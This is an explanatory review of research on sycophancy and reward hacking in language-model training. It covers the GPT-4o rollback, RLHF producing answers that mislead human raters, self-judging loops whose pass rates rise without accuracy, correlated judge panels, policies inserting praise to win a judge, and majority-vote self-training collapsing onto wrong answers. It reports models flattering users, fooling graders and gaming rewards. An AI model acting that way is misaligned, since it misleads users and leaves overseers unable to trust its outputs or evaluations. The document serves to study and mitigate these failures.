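The correction was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, and did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails were glowing as product feedback, and it took someone outside the conversation to see them as a warning.

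### Do models learn to mislead the people who rate them?

The café answer was easy to recognise as flattery. The problem would be harder if training on approval produced wrong answers that people could not recognise as wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a model of similar size wrote computer programs.

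For the reading task, the researchers trained the model against either a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments or a general one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program judged outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten minutes per program, and both earned more for correct verdicts. Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness hardly improved. The false-positive rates below cover questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

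| Setting | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Researchers who later re-examined the code found what they described as major bugs in the reading task. The reward models never received the passage, so they could score an argument only by how it sounded. The model in training received only the opening of the passage, which was too little to determine the answer in more than 86% of cases. The researchers said these bugs made persuasion almost the only way to earn a higher reward.

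They then reran the setting with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat, as Wen and colleagues had found. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it all, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy climbed above 70%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the older model or how the researchers had prompted it, as well as on the missing text.

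The re-examination did not repeat the human judging or rerun the other two settings. About a third of the programming problems had also been truncated, but the re-examiners thought this was unlikely to explain most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in practice, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long source either.

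Given this exchange, the reading experiment provides little evidence about training in which the model and its grader can both see the facts. It is more relevant when neither can. For example, when someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the chatbot gets only one side, and the user may have no way to check its advice. The re-examiners accept that optimising for user feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in commercial products. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive is when companies train on hired annotators' judgements.

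### Sycophancy since the rollback

In its May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company also scored responses for sycophancy and made the scores part of the reward in training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying ones.

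The live figures are better evidence than the fixed test, which may have scored responses the same way the training did. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, which the company also introduced in October 2025 as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts.

Replacing users with an automated scorer may not remove the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for "social harmony" favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. After training under such instructions, a small model agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The gap is modest, even though the researchers had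 picked values likely to produce one.

User approval also remained commercially important. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

More recently, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models prompts designed to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of undeserved agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate how often this happens in everyday use.

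The way a user asks also has a large effect on whether models agree. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on choices with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. Compared with a neutral question, ending with "right?" lowered agreement by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and by 32 points in Claude Fable 5, though it raised agreement slightly in some older models. But when users said they had already settled on an option and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points across all 106.

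Neither option was correct, so Parikh measured deference rather than error. The newer models seem to resist a particular phrasing more than they resist the user's preference. Parikh warns that if developers trained them on similar questions, the models would appear to have stopped deferring on a test that kept using "right?" but would still give way to a user who sounded unsure.

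## A model trained on its own verdicts

OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update after people outside the training loop complained. A training loop can also run without people if the same model writes the answers and grades them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons for training models this way: human preferences may limit a model to human performance, and a reward model trained only once can't improve along with the model it trains. After three rounds, their 70-billion-parameter model had become better at grading and beat several well-known commercial models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which another language model picks the winners.

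In each round, the model answers every question several times, judges the answers without an answer key, and trains on pairs of answers to prefer the accepted one to the rejected one. No step brings in information about which answers are right. If the model accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, the pairs will favour correctness on average, but they will also favour any other trait that makes the model more likely to accept an answer.

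When the same network writes and grades answers, whatever led it to a wrong answer is likely to make that answer look right. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call this danger the self-confirming loop in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, their survey of 1,250 papers on self-improving systems.

### Pass rates that rise without accuracy

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou measured how far such a loop can drift. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with whole-number answers. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and scored every answer from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or higher counting as acceptance.

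GSM8K is easy for this model, so Zhou made it hard by turning off the model's reasoning mode and requiring a fixed format with room for only a final answer and brief working. This held accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers for the training to work on.

Zhou checked the loop by comparing the model's final answers to 1,319 test questions with the answer key, which neither the judge nor the training used. Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

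A control run used the same algorithm and questions but marked answers that matched the key as preferred. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than a point. When the judge's verdicts were the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points in the same comparison, but accuracy did not improve. So rewarding the verdicts, not preference training itself, inflated the pass rate. The accuracy gain in the control run was small, presumably because a model that can't write out its reasoning can't become much more accurate.

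The judge and the policy share their weights, so a higher pass rate could mean that the judge had become more lenient or that the answers had become more convincing. To distinguish these explanations, Zhou kept a copy of the original judge and had it grade wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the acceptance rate rose from 44% to 93%. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

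Training can also make a model a more lenient judge if the reward also applies to the grading step. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had two models write an answer and then grade it, and used the grade as the reward for both steps. On one-sentence news summaries, one model's grades climbed to about 0.95, while its summaries scored about 0.05 against reference summaries. A model trained on the reference scores reached about 0.20. When the model still graded itself but the reward ignored the grade, its grades on summaries were too high by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they set the reward. The incentive therefore explains only part of the overconfidence.

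### How large the gap can get

Let A be the model's accuracy, F the judge's false-positive rate and M its false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge passes a share 1 − M of the correct answers and a share F of the wrong ones, so

pass rate = A(1 − M) + (1 − A)F

Subtracting A gives the gap between pass rate and accuracy:

gap = (1 − A)F − AM

The first term is the wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second is the correct answers it rejects. The figures below combine the accuracies on the full test set with the judge's error rates from one of the three runs.

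| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (A) | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| False-positive rate (F) | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| False-negative rate (M) | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Wrong answers accepted, (1 − A)F | 0.515 | 0.723 |
| Correct answers rejected, AM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Gap | 0.507 | 0.716 |

This run had the smallest gap of the three, slightly below the average of 0.735. The judge was already far too generous before training, and nearly all of the increase came from the false-positive rate.

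The gap can't exceed 1 − A, because F can't be more than 1 and M can't be less than 0. In this experiment the limit is about 0.80, and training brought the gap to more than nine tenths of it. The limit follows from arithmetic (no judge can pass more than 100% of the answers), so it would hold whatever the experiment found. Developers can use it to see where self-judging can do the most damage, which is on tasks the model mostly gets wrong.

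Inflating the pass rate takes both low accuracy and a judge that accepts wrong answers. Zhou therefore ranks settings by F(1 − A), measured before training. Llama-3.1-8B initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and the same training inflated its pass rate less.

The table also shows how well the judge's verdicts separated correct answers from wrong ones. Before training, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, a difference of 31 points. After training, the difference was 6 points. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, if a grader's errors are random, a common training method still learns in the right direction, at a speed proportional to this difference. In one study it covers, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% with clean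 rewards.

A policy can learn to trigger a grader's errors if they depend on what an answer looks like, but not if they are random. Gupta and Joshi conclude that this distinction matters more than how often the grader errs. In Zhou's loop, each round of training reduced the difference that made the verdicts worth learning from.

### Why a panel of judges did not help

An obvious defence is to ask other models. Zhou had a larger Qwen model and judges from two other families, Llama and Gemma, grade the same answers. These figures come from the same run as the table above.

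| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

The unanimous panel averaged 65% over all three runs. Of the 255 wrong answers that newly received all three votes in this run, 117 had previously received none. Although the model was trained only against its own verdicts, the answers it learned to write also won votes from judges that were not used in its training.

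After the model was trained with the panel as the reward, the three judges unanimously accepted 73% of the wrong answers, up from 41%, and accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85%, up from 56%.

Zhou explains this with a shared-signal model, in which each wrong answer has a plausibility s and judge i accepts it with probability qᵢ(s). Zhou assumes that greater plausibility never makes a judge less likely to accept an answer, and that the judges' verdicts are independent given s. The panel's false-positive rate is then the average of q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s) over the wrong answers. This is at least as large as the product of the three judges' individual false-positive rates, because their acceptance probabilities rise and fall together.

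Suppose half of the wrong answers look right, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge alone accepts 50% of the wrong answers. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept only 12.5%, but because they tend to accept the same ones, all three accept 36.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer look right, the unanimous panel accepts 73%, and a majority vote, which accepted 50% before, accepts 97%. Other voting rules have the same problem as long as an extra vote in favour never turns an acceptance into a rejection.

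Assuming that the judges are independent favors the panel, since any further link between them would usually make it worse. The assumption about plausibility is more open to dispute. A judge that checked the arithmetic with a calculator would reject many plausible wrong answers, and a panel that included it could work. So the argument applies only to panels whose judges all go by appearances.

The measured dependence between the judges' errors was also modest. If their errors were independent, judges with the false-positive rates in the table would unanimously accept 47% of the wrong answers. The actual panel accepted 55%. Most of the panel's failure therefore came from each judge's high false-positive rate.

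Zhou's judges are small, but leading models from competing companies can also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs with known verdicts. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same arithmetic as for averaged reward models, n judges with an average error correlation of c provide as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones, so these three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller open judges with a correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to 3.5.

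More independent panels did not always give better verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the truth. The nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. With their average correlation of 0.39, adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

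The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct labels. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. In both studies the answers were fixed, and nobody had trained a policy to exploit the judges' shared errors.

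### Answering before judging

The judge's standard instructions were to solve each problem independently. Under stricter instructions to recompute the answer and reject the candidate when uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on a sample of 128 questions. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the candidate only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate throughout. A Llama judge under the same rule had a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

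Hiding the candidate until the judge had finished worked equally well. On the full test set, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, before and after the policy's training.

Under the matching rule, the judge can accept a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer itself, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems as a judge, so the limit was about 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong solutions often give different numbers. The 71.9% false-positive rate under the stricter instructions is about ten times the limit, so that judge can't have been solving the problems independently as told.

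Zhou also used the blind version as the training reward. In three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the overvaluation never developed. Accuracy again stayed about the same.

This success depended heavily on the set-up. The same model answered about 20% of the questions correctly as the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, and 93% when it solved them as a judge. A developer with such a model could let the policy reason instead. Part of the improvement may also come from extra reasoning rather than from solving the problem before judging the answer. In a repetition with Gemma as the policy, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens (fragments of words) per answer, while the judge that solved the problem first had its reasoning on and could write up to 2,048.

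Making a judge commit to its own solution first helps much less when the judge can't solve the task. In a programming test, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked the one that looked best. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, picking programs this way widened the gap between the pass rate and the true success rate from 20 to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Committing to a solution first cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but the gap grew from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

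Medical images are harder still for this approach. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about such images. When the models judged their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. When a model that had answered wrongly tried the question again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it 79% of the time. A judge that answered the question itself before grading would therefore approve most of the same mistakes. The limit on false positives still holds, but it depends on how often the judge errs on questions the policy got wrong, and a judge with the same weaknesses may err on nearly all of them.

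The models were also more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. Jin and colleagues gave each of the six models wrong answers from all six, without saying who had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written the answer. A different judge should therefore catch some errors that a model would accept in its own work, though Zhou's panel shows that many can remain. When the models used their own verdicts as feedback over five turns, they corrected at most 6% of their initially wrong answers in any of the five question sets. Between 67% and 96% ended up wrong and accepted.

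Jin and colleagues gave the judge a smaller question. The model first identifies a visible detail that would separate its answer from a rival answer. A fresh copy then describes that detail without seeing either answer, and the description decides between them. This lowered the false-positive rate by 14.6 points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. But the same network still processes the image, so a detail that it consistently misreads will keep producing false verdicts.

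### Higher accuracy and longer training

Zhou's policies had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest gaps appeared only with reasoning suppressed. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B was right 84% of the time on a variant of the maths test, and the gap after training was 9 points out of a possible 16. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model was right 89% of the time and the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were correct. A judge can be poor even when the gap is small. On the maths test with reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers.

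Inflation didn't always occur, even at low accuracy. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, it occurred in three of five runs, although all five started from the same model, which had an accuracy of about 24%.

Self-judging can also work very well for a while. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained an untuned version of Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and let it write out its reasoning. The reward increased with the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in training on the true answers. The model probably had much of this ability already, and its verdicts were informative enough to bring it out.

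When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The answers filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. They largely prevented the collapse by showing the judge the true answer to 1% of the questions.

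This result weakens the case that high accuracy protects a model. Zhou treats the starting error rate as the practical limit on the gap because accuracy barely changed in those experiments. If longer training lowers accuracy, the limit rises with the error rate. A developer who measured a gap of a few points at 90% accuracy would still need to keep measuring.

The same pressure appears in larger projects. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained models to predict what a computer system would return after a given action, and used a separate language model to judge the predictions. The policy learned to insert praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team took a tenth of the combined reward from programs that checked the predictions, and showed the judge only the prediction, not the policy's reasoning. This isn't self-reward, because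 the judge was a separate model, but the policy found the same kind of weakness.

### Judges that lean towards yes

Gupta and Joshi found that language-model judges tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones, which makes overvaluation more of a problem than it would be if the two error rates were equal. On one maths test, such a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, whereas a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. There are exceptions, including a reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones.

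Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, reported that a judge's instructions can push it further in that direction. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, checked answers to questions about videos against reference answers. Its prompt contained four worked examples, each ending in a verdict of yes or no. The researchers changed only these examples and compared the judge's verdicts with those of people on 200 answers from each of two datasets.

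| Verdicts in the examples | First dataset (people accepted 56.5%) | Second dataset (people accepted 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| One yes, three no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two yes, two no (two sets) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three yes, one no | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Examples that were mostly acceptances raised the judge's acceptance rate to 20 to 30 points above the human rate, while examples that were mostly rejections did not lower it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept, so rejections in the examples have to offset that tendency before they can change its verdicts. They did not record the judge's underlying probabilities, which would have tested this explanation.

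The evidence is limited to one judge model and one skewed set of examples in each direction, and the set with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types. A prompt with four rejections might well have lowered the rate. Still, developers often pick good answers as their examples, which would push a judge in the direction where the effect was large. The judge was affected even though it could see the reference answers.

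Balanced examples brought the judge's acceptance rate back to within 2.5 points of the human rate, but the judge still disagreed with people on 30% to 41% of individual answers. Its false acceptances and false rejections were about equally common, so they cancelled out in the overall rate.

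## A model rewarded for agreeing with itself

Some training methods drop the step in which a self-judging model grades an answer. They instead reward the model for repeatedly giving the same answer or for being sure of what it wrote. Neither reward needs an answer key, so developers can train on any question they can find, and both have produced large gains in maths. But these rewards depend only on what the model already tends to write, so a consistent mistake is rewarded as much as a correct answer.

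### Agreement and confidence as rewards

The usual agreement reward is a majority vote. The model answers a question many times, and each response y earns

r(y) = 1 if a(y) = m, and 0 otherwise

where a(y) is the final answer in that response and m is the most common final answer among all of them. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used this reward for "test-time reinforcement learning", in which a model trains on the test questions themselves without seeing their answers. They drew 64 responses to each question for the vote and trained on 32 of them.

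A confidence reward needs only one response. One version is the average log-probability that the model gave to the T tokens it wrote in reply to question x:

r(y) = (1/T) · Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This score is never above zero, and it rises towards zero as the model becomes more confident. A response scores −0.69 if each of its tokens had a probability of 0.5, and −0.11 if each had a probability of 0.9.

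Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) pointed out early on, in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, that a model rewarded by voting could win every vote by answering "0" to every maths problem. They preferred to reward responses whose intermediate steps already pointed to their own final answer. This is a more detailed kind of agreement, but it still comes from the model alone.

### How the favourite answer takes over

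He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all these rewards do the same thing, which they call sharpening. The model becomes surer of whatever it favoured at the start. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on answers that a program can check.)

Their argument starts from the standard objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy. The policy that maximises it multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Under voting, r is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer had probability p, its new probability is

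p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The correct answer appears nowhere in this formula.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.40 and the right one with probability 0.30, and spreads the remaining 0.30 over many other answers. With β = 1, each update multiplies the weight of the majority answer by e, or about 2.72. The last column shows what the same updates would do if the reward came from an answer key.

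| Updates | Wrong answer (voting) | Right answer (voting) | Right answer (answer key) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

The right answer's only chance is to win the first vote by luck. With 64 responses, it would do so about 17% of the time. After one update in the wrong direction, its chance of winning the next vote is a few in a million, and nothing in the loop restores it. Drawing more responses doesn't help, because a larger sample more reliably selects the model's most likely answer. With only 8 responses, the right answer would win the first vote about 37% of the time. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that going from 16 to 64 responses per question lowered a model's average test score from 34.7% to 34.4%. They suspect that larger samples strengthen false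 agreement, but a difference this small could be noise.

He et al. prove that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1 if it stays the majority answer and every update makes it more likely. Real training takes only a partial step with each update, so the probability converges more slowly.

The first of those conditions is not always true, because all questions share the model's parameters, so training on one can change the vote on another. When Zuo and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on problems from the AMC, an American school maths competition, its final average accuracy exceeded the accuracy of its initial majority votes by more than 20 points. That could hardly happen if every question had kept its first majority answer. He and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time, for which the best-rewarded response was mostly wrong. The model still went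 from wrong to right on two problems it was not trained on.

A confidence reward usually strengthens the model's existing preference on the question being trained. The same researchers trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with this reward. In 22 cases, its preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

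### Why voting works at first

TTRL raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a collection of 500 competition problems, from 46.7% to 83.4%, and the model improved almost as fast as when it was trained on the true answers. On AIME 2024, a set of problems from a harder American competition, its score rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

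On AIME, only 37% of the majority answers were right early in training, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. A wrong response should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the majority answer, even if that answer is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It happened often at the start because the model's errors were scattered. Its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses, so most wrong responses differed from it.

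Every reward is correct when the majority answer is right. When the majority answer is wrong, rewards are wrong for the responses that match it and for the responses that are actually right. For 92% of all rewards to be correct, these two groups can have made up only about 13% of the responses to questions with a wrong majority.

A high share of correct rewards doesn't mean that training pushes the model toward right answers. When the majority answer to a question is wrong, only wrong responses earn a 1, and right ones earn a 0. The lucky hits, where a wrong response correctly earns a 0 because it differs from the majority, also become rarer as the model becomes surer. In the worked example, 30% of the rewards are correct before training and 3% after three updates. These correct zeros mostly discourage scattered mistakes, so the growth in right answers presumably comes from questions where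 the majority was right, and from any improvement that carries over to the others.

Some of the gain may also come from more concise responses. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The model was probably already capable of solving many of these problems but tended to ramble. On the hardest level, its accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

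The Qwen results need extra caution. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. In another study, the model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after reading the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Qwen had therefore probably seen many of the problems before. But TTRL also raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 and from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024, so familiarity with the questions can't fully explain TTRL's gains.

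### From early gains to collapse

Those runs used small sets of questions. When He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model by voting on about 17,000 problems, it at first matched or beat a model trained on the true answers in accuracy on three competition tests. Then its accuracy fell while the agreement reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

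He and colleagues found this rise and fall with all five rewards they tested. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even when they combined the settings that had made training most stable, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways:

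- **Short responses.** One reward was the product of the token probabilities. Every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1, so ten tokens at 0.9 each earn 0.35 and a hundred earn 0.00003. The model learned to write as little as possible.
- **Repetition.** Averaging over tokens removes the penalty on length, but repeated text is easy to predict and raises the average. Both rewards of this kind led the model to pad its responses with it.
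- **Slow decline.** Voting held up longer, as did self-certainty, a confidence reward that measures how far the model's predictions for each token are from a uniform guess.

In longer runs by Ye and colleagues, self-certainty also ended in confident repetition, but voting produced the most complete collapse. They trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model by voting, with eight responses to each question. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, apparently out of a maximum of 2 with one point for correct formatting, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The model had learned to answer "1" to nearly every question, which is correct for about 2.4% of them.

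According to Ye and colleagues, a model can come to give the same answer to every question because its parameters are shared across questions. Sharpening each question separately would not have this effect. In their simplified account, the model's score for a possible answer includes a part that is the same for every question. When "1" wins some votes, training raises that part for "1", which makes "1" more likely on all the other questions, where it then wins more votes.

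The training algorithm also makes the collapsed state hard to leave. It computes each response's training signal by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight responses say "1", each of them gets a signal of +0.38, and the eighth gets −2.65 even if it is right. If all eight say "1", they all get a perfect reward, but every signal is zero because each reward equals the average, so the model stops learning. The proof ignores the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point, so it doesn't establish that collapse must happen. The model still collapsed in the experiments, which included a small penalty.

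The problem takes longer to appear in a stronger model. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters rose from 76.3% to 79.8% under voting, then fell to 75.1%, below where it started. Ye and colleagues got a much steadier result (80.3% at the end) by withholding the training signal from the tokens of the final answer, so the model could reach agreement only by changing its reasoning. This prevents the easiest way of reaching a false consensus but gives the model no new information about which answers are right.

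### Small question sets and stronger starting models

The number of training problems makes a large difference. He and colleagues ran 600 training steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. They got the same result when they repeated the runs at 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds.

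Their explanation is that a model can memorise its favourite answers to 32 problems through small, local changes that leave its general behaviour unchanged. The KL divergence from the starting model supports this, since it reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. It may also help that unanimous groups produce zero signal. A 600-step run on 32 problems uses each problem 600 times, so most votes soon become unanimous and stop changing the model. A run on 16,384 problems uses each one about once, so split votes keep occurring.

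This would explain why training on a short test can work when training on a large corpus fails. Training with voting on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved the model's accuracy on both those problems and AIME 2024, and accuracy did not fall later.

The starting model also affects how soon collapse happens. With the same voting reward, a basic Llama model failed by step 40 and a basic Qwen model by about step 200, while a version of the Qwen model with further training on worked reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. He and colleagues use the time to collapse to estimate how much a starting model would gain from ordinary training on true answers. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct. A unanimous wrong vote makes every reward wrong, so at roughly this step the model agrees with itself on nearly everything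 and is nearly always wrong.

With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer gained more from training on true answers. Measuring the time to collapse used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs. Seven models is a small sample, but even a rough ranking might help a developer choose between candidates.

They describe the measure as needing no true answers, but that is correct only for the training. Knowing when fewer than 1% of rewards are correct requires comparing the rewards with the true answers. A developer without an answer key could run the same training but could not tell when this happened.

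### A wrong consensus without a collapse

A model that answers "1" to everything is easy to catch without an answer key, because the number of different answers in a batch falls. But a model can also settle on one answer to each question, give it every time, and be wrong on many questions. This is harder to detect because its responses remain varied and fluent, and its reward is high for right and wrong answers alike.

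He and colleagues produced this state deliberately. They chose 32 problems on which almost all of the model's initial majority votes were wrong and trained it on them. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, though the agreement reward had converged as usual. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. The training therefore did not harm the model's general ability, but it entrenched wrong answers to the training questions, which in test-time training are the ones the developer wants answered.

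*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same damage in ordinary runs by following each problem separately. Across three models, 44.5% of problems were answered correctly from start to finish. The models got worse at another 21.6%, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Average accuracy still rose, mostly because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve, and this rise hid the losses.

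On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B was harmed most, getting worse on 53.8% of problems and newly solving 0.2%. Its average score still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If it had got all the worsened problems completely wrong, the score could not have exceeded 46.2%, so it probably still solved many of them some of the time. Stronger models were harmed much less. Qwen3-4B got worse on 0.8% of the same problems and newly solved 0.4%.

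On the Llama problems that got worse or ended up always wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Problems that got worse rarely recovered. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar cases, in which a small Qwen model's majority vote solved AMC problems at first but later failed on them. The paper attributes these failures to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

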